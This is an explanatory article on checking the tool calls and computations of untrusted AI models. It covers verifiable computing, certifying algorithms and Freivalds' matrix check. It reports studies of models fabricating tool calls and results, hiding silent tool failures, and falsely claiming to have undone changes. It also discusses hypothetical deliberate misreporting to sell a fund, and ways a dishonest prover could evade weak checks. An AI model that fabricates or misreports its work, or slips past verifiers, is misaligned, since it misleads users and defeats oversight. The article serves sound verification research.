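# Checking the computations and tool calls of an untrusted AI model

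## What must be checked when a language model uses a tool?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time, using patterns it learned from very large collections of writing. On its own, it cannot look up today's share prices or send a payment, so developers connect it to tools such as calculators, search engines, databases, and programs that send mail or move money. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, that names a program and states its inputs. Ordinary software runs the program and returns the output, and the model then writes an answer for the user.

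The user at the end of this chain sees a sentence such as "your investment returned 15% a year". She did none of the work behind it and often cannot inspect it. Computer scientists have studied the general problem since the early 1990s, under names such as "checking computations" and "verifiable computing". They study how someone with a weak computer can check that a stronger one did a computation properly, using less computation than repeating it would take. The problem arose in practice early on, when some participants in SETI@home, which spread the search for extraterrestrial signals over volunteers' home computers, altered the software to send back plausible results without doing the work.

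The work of a language model with tools is harder to check in one respect than the work of SETI@home volunteers, because the model also chooses which computation to run. The organisers of SETI@home made that choice for the volunteers.

### From the question to the answer

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides tool use into five stages. The developer's application sends the model a question and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the code, then sends the output back, and the model writes its final response or asks for another call. The model only requests calls, and the ordinary program around it, called the runtime, carries them out. The runtime may belong to the developer or to the provider, the company whose servers run the model and sometimes its tools.

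Suppose a user says that an investment was worth 100, rose to 150 after one year and fell to 120 after the second, and asks for the average yearly return. The system has two tools available, both of which accept a list of year-end values. The mean tool averages the yearly percentage changes. The compound tool finds the constant yearly rate that would take the first value to the last. The system's path from question to answer involves six separate claims, any one of which can be false while the other five are true.

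The claim at the question is that the model's reading of the words matches what the user wants to know. "Average yearly return" has two ordinary readings, one compounded and one not. Profile's *Unit Trusts & Collective Investments* (2026), a handbook for fund investors, advises readers to ask whether "average annual returns" are compounded, because the difference can be significant. For American mutual funds, the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Disclosure of Mutual Fund After-Tax Returns* refers to a standardized formula for average annual total returns, so readers don't have to choose. The formula gives fund disclosures a specification, which is a precise statement of what counts as a correct answer. A person typing into a chat window rarely supplies one. In this example, the user wants to know how fast her money grew.

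Next, the model chooses which tool to call, if any, and with which arguments. The chosen program must suit the question. According to OpenAI, the model determines by default when to use tools and how many, but a developer can make the choice instead by forcing one particular function. The model has little information about the tools, mainly the names and descriptions that the developer wrote, so the two return tools look much alike if both descriptions contain the word "average". *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of whether models notice their own tool errors, defines a selection error as picking an existing but unsuitable tool, and often attributes it to an incorrect goal or a misunderstanding of what the tool is for. A wrong tool choice can therefore result from misreading the question in the previous step.

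The arguments are part of the tool choice, but they can be wrong in different ways, so the claim that they describe the user's case should be checked separately. Software can check their form against a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the inputs a tool permits. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model follow that schema. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts tool errors by where a system can detect them. With only the list of tools and their schemas, a system can detect a nonexistent tool, an invented or missing field, or a value of the wrong type. It can't detect that the model confused two tools if the arguments fit both. For example, the list 100, 150, 120 is valid input for either of the two return tools. Errors like this are now the larger problem. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) finds that the main difficulty has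 moved from syntax to meaning.

Well-formed arguments can also misdescribe the case. If the model had passed only 100 and 120, either tool would have correctly returned 20% for a one-year investment, but the question was not about a one-year investment. When a request omits a value that the tool needs, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking for it, according to a study discussed in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures.

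The check at execution is whether the named program ran on the given arguments. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe a failure in which the model simulates a result without calling the program. They consider this the most corrosive tool error for research because the output looks like a measurement but did not come from an instrument or a dataset.

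The tool result is what the tool returned, not what the model later writes about it. The claim to check is that the result arrived complete and unchanged. Ding and colleagues list silent failures in which the model receives an empty result, a truncated one or an outdated cached copy, and may treat it as normal.

Finally, the model's reported answer must agree with the tool result. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a diagnostic test, distinguishes between a model that calls a tool but doesn't use the data it returns and one that adds invented data. Misreporting a result can matter more when the tool acts on the world than when it only returns information. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) describes responses that claim success when the requested change did not happen, and others that report failure when the requested state already holds. A user who believes a false report of failure may send the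 same payment twice.

### A correct execution of the wrong tool

The investment gained 50% in the first year and lost 20% in the second, so 100 became 120. The mean tool returns (50% − 20%) / 2 = 15%, and the compound tool returns √(120/100) − 1, which is about 9.54%. Neither tool has a bug, but only the compound tool returns the annual rate that turns 100 into 120 over two years. At 15% a year, 100 would become 132.25.

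Even if the user had a flawless proof that the mean tool ran on the list 100, 150, 120 and returned 15%, she would still have the wrong answer to her question.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) has exact terms for the gap. Let P be a program, φ a condition on the state before it runs, and ψ a condition relating the state before to the state after. P is partially correct if, for all states s and t,

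φ(s) holds and P, started in s, finishes in t ⟹ ψ(s, t) holds.

Verification establishes this implication under the declared assumptions, while validation assesses whether φ and ψ capture the requested property. For the mean tool, φ might require at least two positive values, and ψ might require the output to equal the arithmetic mean of the yearly changes. The implication holds, but whether ψ is the right condition depends on what the user wanted, which can't be determined by examining P.

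The same work warns that when an agent writes its own specification, a successful proof is useful only together with evidence about that specification. One way to cheat is to restrict the inputs to an easy case. In the example of the return tools, suppose ψ now requires the compound rate, which the user wants, but φ allows only investments that change by the same percentage every year. The two averages are equal on those inputs, so there is a valid proof that the mean tool computes the compound rate, but it does not cover an investment that went up by half and then down by a fifth.

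The finished answer doesn't reveal the error either. Ding and colleagues observe that a finding from the wrong tool looks identical in the final report to one from the right tool, since systems rarely log what a better tool would have produced. A wrong call can also return the right number. If the model had typed 130 in place of 150, the compound tool would still have returned 9.54%, because its formula uses only the first value, the last value and the number of years. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of records that AI agents leave behind, notes that even a correct answer does not reveal whether the tool calls were justified. A tool can also be a bad choice because it has wider permissions than the task requires, which the answer would not show. Ding and colleagues cite work in which agents frequently chose such tools, especially after a temporary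 failure.

### The party that proves and the party that checks

In the theory of proofs, a prover does the work and must convince a verifier, which has less computing power or less information, that it did the work correctly. Which party is the prover depends on the claim. In the flow that OpenAI describes, the developer's application runs the tool, so the developer needs no proof that the tool ran, but the developer's customer, who sees only the answer, does. When the claim is that the tool suited the question, the model is the prover, and the developer and the customer are both verifiers.

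Completeness is the property that the verifier accepts correct work. Soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a wrong claim, whatever the prover does. With ε for the soundness error:

- if the claim is true and the prover follows the procedure, Pr[verifier accepts] = 1;
- if the claim is false, then for every possible prover, Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ ε.

(Some procedures allow a probability slightly less than 1 in the first line.) The probability comes from random choices that the verifier makes and the prover cannot predict. A check needs both properties, because a verifier could be complete by accepting everything, with a soundness error of 1, or have a soundness error of 0 by rejecting everything.

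The most important part of the definition of soundness error is "for every possible prover". A checker that catches 99 of 100 wrong answers in a test collection has a 1% miss rate on that collection, but its soundness error may be much higher, because a prover that knows the checker may find a kind of wrong answer that the checker always accepts.

Soundness also applies only to claims that someone submits. "The mean tool returns 15% on this list" is true, so a good verifier should accept it. A verifier could catch the user's problem only if someone submitted a different claim, that her money grew at a rate of 15%.

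A verifier can be the weaker party in any or all of three respects. It may lack computing power, in which case checking must take less computation than repeating the work, or delegation gains nothing. This gap hardly exists in the investment example, since a pocket calculator can redo both averages. It appears when the tool simulates ten thousand portfolios, or when the verifier must check the run of the language model that chose the tool. The verifier may also lack knowledge. A user who doesn't know there are two kinds of average return cannot object to 15%, however fast her computer is. Finally, the verifier may lack access to the machine. A government agency with its own data centre and economists would have the computing power and the knowledge, but it would still have to trust the provider's account of what ran on the provider's servers. Wang and colleagues point out that a record without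 protection against later changes is only as trustworthy as the party holding it.

### Mistakes, deliberate misreports and dishonest providers

Suppose the user receives 15%. The model may have made a mistake or misreported on purpose, or the provider may have swapped the model or altered a result. These possibilities need different checks because they leave the verifier with different evidence to rely on.

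A model that makes only honest mistakes makes them at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. So its measured error rates are informative, and its own account of what it did is worth reading, though it may be wrong. *CRITICTOOL* has a separate class for errors caused by the environment, such as an unstable web service. These errors don't involve deceit either, and a check on execution must also handle them.

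Here, a model gives a wrong output "on purpose" if the output departs from information the model had, in a direction that serves an objective it acquired from training or instructions. The departure may depend on what the checker can see. This definition need not imply anything about the model's inner life. For example, a model instructed to sell a fund might use the mean tool to report its returns. The arithmetic mean of yearly returns is never lower than the compound rate, and the two are equal only if every year's return is the same, so this error never makes a fund look worse. Such a model's explanations of its own behavior lose most of their value as evidence. Wang and colleagues distinguish records that the runtime emits from statements that the agent makes about itself, and rate the statements as the weakest kind of evidence. They treat even a written chain of reasoning as something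 the model produced, not as an observation of the computation behind the output.

If the provider is dishonest, the model may not be at fault. The provider may run a cheaper model than the one it sells, return a stored value without running the tool, or edit the answer before returning it. Runtime records would be good evidence against a model that misreports its tool use, but here the provider produces those records, so the verifier needs evidence that the provider cannot forge.

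| Step | The model makes a mistake | The model misreports on purpose | The provider swaps or alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Takes "average" to mean the arithmetic mean | Understands the question and answers a more convenient one | Cuts or rewrites the user's text before the model receives it |
| Tool choice | Confuses two tools with similar descriptions | Picks the mean tool because 15% sells the fund | Lets a cheaper model make the choice |
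| Arguments | Omits the value 150 | Leaves out a bad year | Changes the values on their way to the tool |
| Execution | Writes a number from memory and takes it for a tool result | Simulates a call and presents the number as computed | Returns a stored value and runs nothing |
| Tool result | Overlooks that the return is empty or cut short | No opening if an honest runtime keeps the record | Replaces 9.54% with 15% |
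| Reported answer | Calls 9.54% the total gain over two years | Writes 15% although the tool returned 9.54% | Edits the final text |

At the tool choice step, the cases in all three columns can produce the same call to the mean tool, with the list 100, 150, 120. A checker cannot tell from the record of that call whether the model was confused or dishonest, or whether the model that the user paid for made the choice.

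## How often do models choose the wrong tool or misreport its result?

Measured rates of invented tool calls and results range from 0% to about 80% of runs. Much of that variation comes from the test set-up, especially the runtime, so a published rate measures a model together with the software around it.

### Answers written before the tool runs

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Most of these tools always return the same value for the same arguments, so Gurram could recompute the correct result of a call and compare it with the model's answer. All 13 models are older than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and one is GPT-3.5-Turbo.

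The fabrication rates come from runs that Gurram calls "semantic-wrong". In these runs, the test software replaced one important argument in the model's first tool call with a wrong value that the tool would still accept, such as Manchester instead of London. The model then received the result for the wrong value and continued the task. Ten of the models did 200 such tasks each and the other three did 50.

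A run counts as fabricated only if the model obtained no tool output and still asserted a result or an action that required a tool. Despite the name, the rates therefore don't measure how often models fabricated in response to the swapped argument. If the model never made a call, the software had nothing to swap.

By this rule, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B fabricated in 0% of runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash in 38.5% and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B in 42.5%. Six of the nine proprietary models fell between 8% and 18%. These are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge flagged in the same runs. The judge's labels put Gemini-2.0-Flash at 65.5%, but no human has checked those labels yet.

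The runtime caused much of this. A model was supposed to write a line requesting an action, wait for the result, and then write a final answer. But nothing made the model stop after the request, and the runtime checked for a final answer before it checked for a request. If a model wrote both in one uninterrupted output, the runtime accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the request. In the investment example, the model would request the compound tool and write "about 9%" on the next line, and the user would receive that figure although no tool had run.

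The proprietary models produced 1,350 semantic-wrong runs, of which 469 contained no tool call. In 462 of those, the model wrote the action and the final answer in one completion. The judge labeled 272 of the 469 runs as fabrications. Some of the other answers held only a placeholder and made no false claim.

Still, the model itself wrote a result before one existed. A better runtime would have stopped the model after the request and run the tool. The same model can behave differently under another interface. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% when it could return them as separate structured messages. Simulating the tools seems to matter less. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and 80 tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

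People who read only the answers can miss these fabrications. Three annotators labelled 100 runs as correct or incorrect, using a short description of each task instead of the true values. Gurram could check 85 of the runs by recomputation, and the majority label disagreed with that check on 18 of them. In eight of those 18, the model had described a plausible result without running a tool. A signed record of executed calls would have shown that no tool had run.

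### Tools that fail without reporting it

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced the model to call a tool and then returned something it could not use. Their 1,024 test items cover 16 fictional settings, such as banking and flight information, and eight kinds of failure. In a typical item, the model has to look up an account balance. The tool returns the status "ok", but with "#Zx!!" in place of the balance. If the model retries, it gets the same result every time.

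The main model was Gemini-2.5-Flash, released in 2025, and the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro labelled its responses. A response counts as dishonest if it presents a value without any warning, or if it declines to answer and gives a false reason, such as a privacy policy that does not exist. "Dishonest" here describes the response, not the model's intent. Not every dishonest response contains an invented number, since "The current balance is #Zx!!" also counts as a fabrication.

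The headline rate of 14.10% represents 97 dishonest responses to 688 of the 1,024 items. Sethi and colleagues left out the other 336 because those items request information that the tool was never supposed to provide, so a model that refuses for that reason is telling the truth. The 97 dishonest responses split by type of failure as follows (counts are calculated from the published percentages).

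| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses, out of 86 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0 | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0 | 0.0% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 39 | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 20 | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 16 | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 12 | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 7 | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | ok | 3 | 3.5% |

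The model never responded dishonestly when the tool reported an error. When the tool failed but returned the status "ok", the model responded dishonestly in 97 of 516 cases (18.8%) across all six kinds of failure. The often-quoted rate of 45.3% applies only to redacted values.

The model, its instructions and the kinds of question were the same throughout, so the contrast shows that this model reports a failure reliably when the tool result states it, and much less reliably when it has to infer the failure from the content. The rates within the "ok" group fit this explanation, since they are highest when something appears where the answer should be and lowest when the value is visibly absent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which tested agents on failing files, databases and web services, also traced fabrication to the moment when agents first received faulty data and accepted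 it, before they had retried anything or drifted from the task.

This suggests a simple fix outside the model. A runtime that detects an empty or redacted value could change the status to "error" before the model receives it. Sethi and colleagues propose this fix but did not test it. When they instead added an instruction that made the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, the dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%.

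The evidence has some weaknesses. The judge belongs to the same model family as the model it judged, and one person checked its labels on a sample of 30 responses. The researchers ran only part of the experiment on three other models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. All three fabricated more often when instructed to base the answer on the tool's value than when given neutral instructions.

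### A model without its tools

In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to prediction tools for metal 3D printing. For a given laser power and speed, the tools estimate how much molten metal will spatter and whether the print is likely to have a defect. The researchers ran 145 prompts five times each, for a total of 725 runs, then repeated them all with the same instructions but an empty tool list.

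Without tools, the model wrote a fake tool call as ordinary text in 80.4% of runs. In 17.5% of all runs it also wrote a fake result, such as a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval. In another 62.9% of all runs it stopped after the call, so the user would have seen code but no number. The model never said that it had no access to its tools.

The 80.4% comes from a test whose instructions told the model to use tools for every quantitative answer, so it is not a general rate of lying about tools. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani think these instructions probably encouraged the imitation. When they repeated the test with neutral instructions that only gave the model a role, the fake tool calls disappeared, but the model still gave unsupported answers. In 90% of the 505 runs that asked for predictions or settings, it gave numbers, verdicts or recommendations, and it never mentioned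 that it had no predictive model to consult. It attributed only 5% of these answers to a model or a database, so most were guesses without a stated source rather than forged tool results.

A third version told the model to say when no tool was available and not to invent outputs. The model then disclosed the lack of a tool in 80% of answers, though 70% still gave estimates. Another 16% gave a substantive answer without disclosing that there was no tool.

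With its tools connected, the same model reported their outputs accurately. It stated a spatter value in 385 of the scored runs and a defect class in 344, and every one matched what the tool had returned. But when a user asked for a power or speed outside the permitted range, the tool adjusted the value and reported the adjustment but not the range. In 8 of 50 such runs, the model made up a wrong range. After the researchers added the range to the tool's output, the model was correct in all 50.

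### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

Researchers usually report tool choice as two accuracies. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey, gives the formulas. Suppose task i has Tᵢ steps, and an expert has labelled each step j with the correct tool ℓᵢⱼ. If the model picks the tool pᵢⱼ, then

selection accuracy = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{pᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ} / Σᵢ Tᵢ,

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If the model makes Kᵢ tool calls in task i, and vᵢₖ is 1 when call k has arguments that are both well formed and right for the task, then

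argument accuracy = Σᵢ Σₖ vᵢₖ / Σᵢ Kᵢ.

Long tasks count for more in both averages. A model that gets all four steps of one task right and fails the only step of another has a selection accuracy of 80%, although it failed half the tasks. Argument accuracy also leaves out calls that the model should have made but didn't, because its denominator includes only the calls the model made.

The selection formula assumes that every step has a single correct tool, but often several would work. In 22 of 50 runs where *AgentAM*'s prompts called for a scan along one line, the model used the grid-scan tool with one axis fixed, which gives the same information. *AgentAM* counted these runs as correct and reported a score of 100%, which would have been 56% if they had been counted as errors.

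The labels must also be right. Gurram audited the answer key that came with the simulated tasks and found that the stored sequence of calls contradicted the user's question in 360 of 945 cases. Scoring against the faulty key would have lowered the measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. Even a careful labeller has to decide what a question means. If the labeller had taken "average" in the investment question to mean the arithmetic mean, the mean tool would count as the correct choice and 15% as a success.

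The best models now make few mistakes on simple requests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that frontier models are consistently good at choosing one function and filling in its arguments, but still struggle with longer exchanges and with recognising when not to call a tool. In *RecToolBench* (2026), a test that uses recommendation requests, proprietary models chose the right tool 100% of the time when the task needed only one. Small models did worse, though the two described here are now old. The best small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, chose the right tool 58% of the time. Gemma-3-4B named a tool that existed in 99% of cases but the right one in only 49%, so checking only that the tool exists would have let through a wrong choice in about half of cases.

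Argument accuracy is also high when the request is clear. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the intended power and speed in 320 of 325 *AgentAM* runs (98.5%), including runs where it had to convert units or do arithmetic first. Four of the five failures involved colloquial values. For example, the model turned "a bit over a meter a second" into exactly one metre per second. It did worse when the request was ambiguous. Asked to "Compare 250 and 350", it treated both numbers as powers and picked a speed without saying so. Across the ambiguous prompts, it asked a question or stated its assumption in only 68% of runs.

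Large collections of tools make the choice harder even for recent models. *TRACER* (2026) gives the model a shortlist instead of the full collection. Cutting the list from 128 tools to five raised GPT-5.4's selection accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on the main test, so it must have chosen wrongly at least 4.7% of the time with the full list. On a set of banking tasks, however, GPT-5.4 did better with the full list. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests models on long tasks with very many tools. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, finished 77.06% of the tasks, and most others finished fewer than 60%. Tasks can fail for reasons other than tool choice, so these figures don't measure how often models chose the wrong tool.

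The older models in Gurram's study look much worse, but their scores reflect several kinds of failure. On ordinary tasks without swapped arguments, o3-mini made all the required calls in 82.9% of runs, GPT-4.1-mini in 73.5% and Gemini-2.0-Flash in 5.9%. A run fails this test if the model picks the wrong tool, makes no call, or makes a call that the tool rejects. Rejections were likely because the prompt didn't include the argument names, so the models had to guess them. The share of runs with correct arguments was at most 3.9 points lower for any model, so models that made the right calls usually got the arguments right too.

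When a wrong argument gets through, the model rarely corrects it. Gurram paired each run that had a swapped argument with a normal run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs over seven models. The swap raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among the 376 pairs in which the tool accepted every call in the swapped run, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The model could have detected the swap when, for example, it requested the weather for London and received the weather for Manchester. But in most of the runs that the swap turned from right to wrong, the model never repeated the call with the correct argument.

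### Mistakes or deliberate misreports

Experiments with artificial tools may not reflect ordinary use. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 public problem reports about coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures. They labelled 86 of these as deception, meaning that the model claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. In one case, a model said it had undone a forbidden change to a configuration file, but the change was still there. They labelled 53 as fabrication, which requires forged evidence such as a fake terminal log. They use both labels to describe the output, not the model's intent, and one incident can carry both. These counts don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well, and users are more likely to report serious failures than trivial ones.

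The fabrications Gurram reports mostly look like mistakes, not deliberate misreports. The model had no tool result to contradict, and the runtime turned its premature answer into a final one. The fake calls in *AgentAM* also look like mistakes, since they appeared when instructions demanded tool use and disappeared when instructions were neutral. The 16% of answers that disclosed nothing despite an explicit instruction are harder to excuse, but a model can fail to follow an instruction without intending to mislead the user.

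The results of Sethi and colleagues are the most ambiguous. The model reported every signalled error honestly, which counts against a general tendency to hide failures. But the drop to 0.87% with the added status line means that the model could usually recognise an unusable value when told to check for one, yet without that line it often answered anyway. It may simply not have checked. It may also have learned in training to give an answer whenever it can, and a false report that serves such an objective would be deliberate. Consistent with this second explanation, the agent framework CrewAI, whose instructions demanded a final answer most firmly, produced the highest dishonest rate, 24.67%, although the researchers measured it with a somewhat different procedure.

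An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the model a reason to prefer a particular wrong value, such as the 15% that sells the fund, and by varying whether a checker can see the tool result. Gurram, Sethi and colleagues, and Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani did neither, so their rates can't be used as a soundness error, which covers every possible prover.

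## How can a wrong result be caught without repeating the work?

For many computations, confirming an answer takes far less work than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 may take dozens of trial divisions, but if a tool returns 83 and 97, the user can confirm that their product is 8,051 with one multiplication, without knowing how the tool found them or whether anyone tampered with it. The user can confirm the compound return in the investment example the same way. It is the value of r that solves 100 × (1 + r)² = 120, and substituting 9.54% for r gives 119.99, which is 120 apart from rounding.

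### Answers that come with a witness

Some answers need extra evidence if they are to be checked without repeating the work. The survey *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which version 4.2 of the mathematics program Mathematica was asked for the smallest x with x = 1 and x = 2. No number meets both conditions, but the program returned 2. A user can find this error by substituting 2 into the conditions. If the program had correctly answered "no solution", though, the user would have had nothing to substitute.

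A proof that there is no solution can still be short. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0 = −1, which is impossible. Mehlhorn's lecture slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, give the general rule for a system of linear equations Ax = b, where A holds the coefficients and b the right-hand sides. A solution x proves that the system is solvable, and a vector c with cᵀA = 0 and cᵀb ≠ 0 proves that it isn't. Multiplying each equation by its entry in c and adding the results gives zero on the left but a nonzero number on the right. In the Mathematica example, c is (1, −1).

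Extra evidence of this kind is a witness, and a certifying algorithm is one that returns a witness with every answer. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, define the idea with the same φ and ψ that describe partial correctness. Let x be the input, y the answer and w the witness. The checker tests a condition W such that

φ(x) and W(x, y, w) ⟹ ψ(x, y).

Someone proves this implication once, and the checker then tests W for each new answer. The program that produced y and w does not appear in the implication, so the guarantee holds even if that program is full of errors or an adversary wrote it.

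The greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2. An extended version of Euclid's method computes this and also returns the numbers −9 and 47, which satisfy −9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2. The checker confirms this equation and that 2 divides both 240 and 46. Any common divisor of 240 and 46 must divide the left side of the equation, so it must also divide 2 and cannot be larger than 2. The user has to understand this short argument but not Euclid's method.

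Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted certifying algorithms after a bug in LEDA, their software library. Since 1991, LEDA had included a test of whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993, a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the mistake. When the later version declares a network planar, it also describes a drawing without crossings. When it declares a network non-planar, it points to a part of the network that has one of two basic forms that can't be drawn without crossings.

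Checkers can have bugs too. The LEDA developers thought theirs were simple enough to be obviously correct. One checker was for a program that finds the largest matching in a network, meaning the largest set of connections in which no two share an endpoint. The program also had to return a witness that no larger matching existed. As Abdulaziz and colleagues report, an attempt to prove the checker correct revealed that it never tested whether the connections belonged to the network. A program could have passed by returning the right number of invented connections. An ordinary bug is unlikely to produce exactly that output, but a dishonest prover could do so deliberately, and soundness error covers dishonest provers.

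Negative answers often need the longest certificates. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Anyone can test the values it finds, but the answer that none exist needs a proof. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) notes that certificates for these negative answers have let proof software use external solvers. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) uses the same approach for a large search, which had to show that sorting circuits with 11 or 12 inputs need at least a certain number of comparisons. The search program produces a certificate, and a much simpler, formally verified program checks it.

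In 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but of no certificate for a network's minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits the network in two. They also proved that any deterministic program can be made to certify its answers without becoming much slower, but their construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, which is rarely available.

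### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

A verifier that makes random choices sometimes needs no witness. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a check for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) credits his algorithm with pioneering the study of certifying algorithms.

Write a matrix as a list of its rows, and let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The true product AB is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The prover claims C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with 51 in place of 50. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, set out the steps of the original check:

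1. Choose a random vector r whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply the claimed product by it to get Cr.
3. Multiply B by r, and then A by the result, to get A(Br).

The verifier accepts if the two vectors are equal. They always are when C = AB, so the verifier never rejects a correct product. It doesn't compute AB, because it only multiplies matrices by vectors. In the example, r has four possible values.

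| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so one round catches it half the time.

The same bound holds for every wrong product of any size. Let D = AB − C. The verifier accepts exactly when Dr = 0. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry dᵢⱼ that is not zero. Entry i of Dr is

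(Dr)ᵢ = dᵢⱼrⱼ + t,

where t is the sum of the other terms in that row and does not depend on rⱼ. Suppose the verifier has chosen every entry of r except rⱼ. If rⱼ = 0, the sum is t, and if rⱼ = 1, it is t + dᵢⱼ. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero. Each value of rⱼ has probability 1/2, so the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2. After k independent rounds, the soundness error is at most 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 20 this is 1 in 1,048,576.

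Fewer rounds are enough if each entry of r can take more values. *Maverick* (2026) gives the bound for a finite field F, a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided within the set. If the verifier draws the entries of r from all of F, at most one of the |F| possible values of rⱼ makes the sum zero, so a single round has a soundness error of at most 1/|F|.

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. One round of the check takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. In the 2 × 2 example, a round takes 12 multiplications and redoing the work takes only 8, so checking is slower. For n = 1,000, a round takes 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for redoing the work, and 20 rounds take 6% of the original work. For n = 10,000, 20 rounds take 0.6%. Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but the best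 known ones still take substantially more than n² operations.

On real hardware, the saving starts at larger matrix sizes, because graphics chips run large multiplications more efficiently than the narrow ones in the check. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, a preprint from the company Ashiba Research, timed ten rounds of the check on Nvidia's H100 chip. They took 185% as long as the multiplication at n = 1,024, 8.1% as long at n = 4,096 and 0.48% as long at n = 32,768. With a less precise number format common in AI training, the figure at n = 32,768 was 2.69%. If B is a single vector, the check saves nothing at any size because, as *Maverick* notes, it takes about as much work as the product.

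The prover must not know r before it fixes C. Huang and Abraham's method for catching hardware faults instead compares the sums of the rows and columns, which is equivalent to using the same vector of ones every time. Ji and colleagues give a product in which swapping two columns leaves all of these sums unchanged, and memory faults do swap columns. A dishonest prover can evade this check even more easily. In the example above, it could claim [[20, 21], [42, 51]], which has the correct row and column sums although all four entries are wrong. A random r still exposes this claim half the time.

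Nobody knows how to match the speed of Freivalds' check without randomness. Künnemann (2018) found in *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* that the hard case is many errors that cancel each other out. When only one entry of an n × n matrix product is wrong, a method without randomness can find and correct it in time proportional to n².

The verifier also needs A and B. A provider may want to keep its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) secret and publish only a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights in advance without revealing them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a verifier who has only the commitment can't multiply the weights by r.

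Computers usually round numbers to a limited number of digits, so A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when the product is correct. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) measures this difference and sets the tolerance at a multiple of it. Errors smaller than the tolerance can go undetected no matter how many rounds the verifier runs, and a prover that knows the tolerance can keep its changes below it. Veit changed single entries of products by varying amounts, with 40 trials for each amount. On the H100, the check caught none of the errors at half the detection threshold, 82% at the threshold, and all of them at 1.5 times the threshold or more.

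### Program checkers and self-testing

Freivalds' check relies on a rule that relates a matrix product to easier products, and other functions obey similar rules. In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) studied program checkers, which test the answer of an ordinary program that returns no witness. A checker may run the program on further inputs and test whether the answers are consistent with each other.

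Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed a related pair of methods. A self-tester estimates whether a program is right on most inputs. If it is, a self-corrector can use the program to compute the right answer for any input, including inputs the program gets wrong.

Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains both with a program P that computes remainders. Suppose P(x) should be the remainder of x after division by 7. Remainders obey two rules:

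- P(x₁) + P(x₂) and P(x₁ + x₂) have the same remainder after division by 7.
- P(z + 1) and P(z) + 1 have the same remainder after division by 7.

The self-tester chooses many random inputs and counts how often P breaks each rule. It needs both rules because a program that always returns 0 satisfies the first (0 + 0 = 0) but breaks the second every time.

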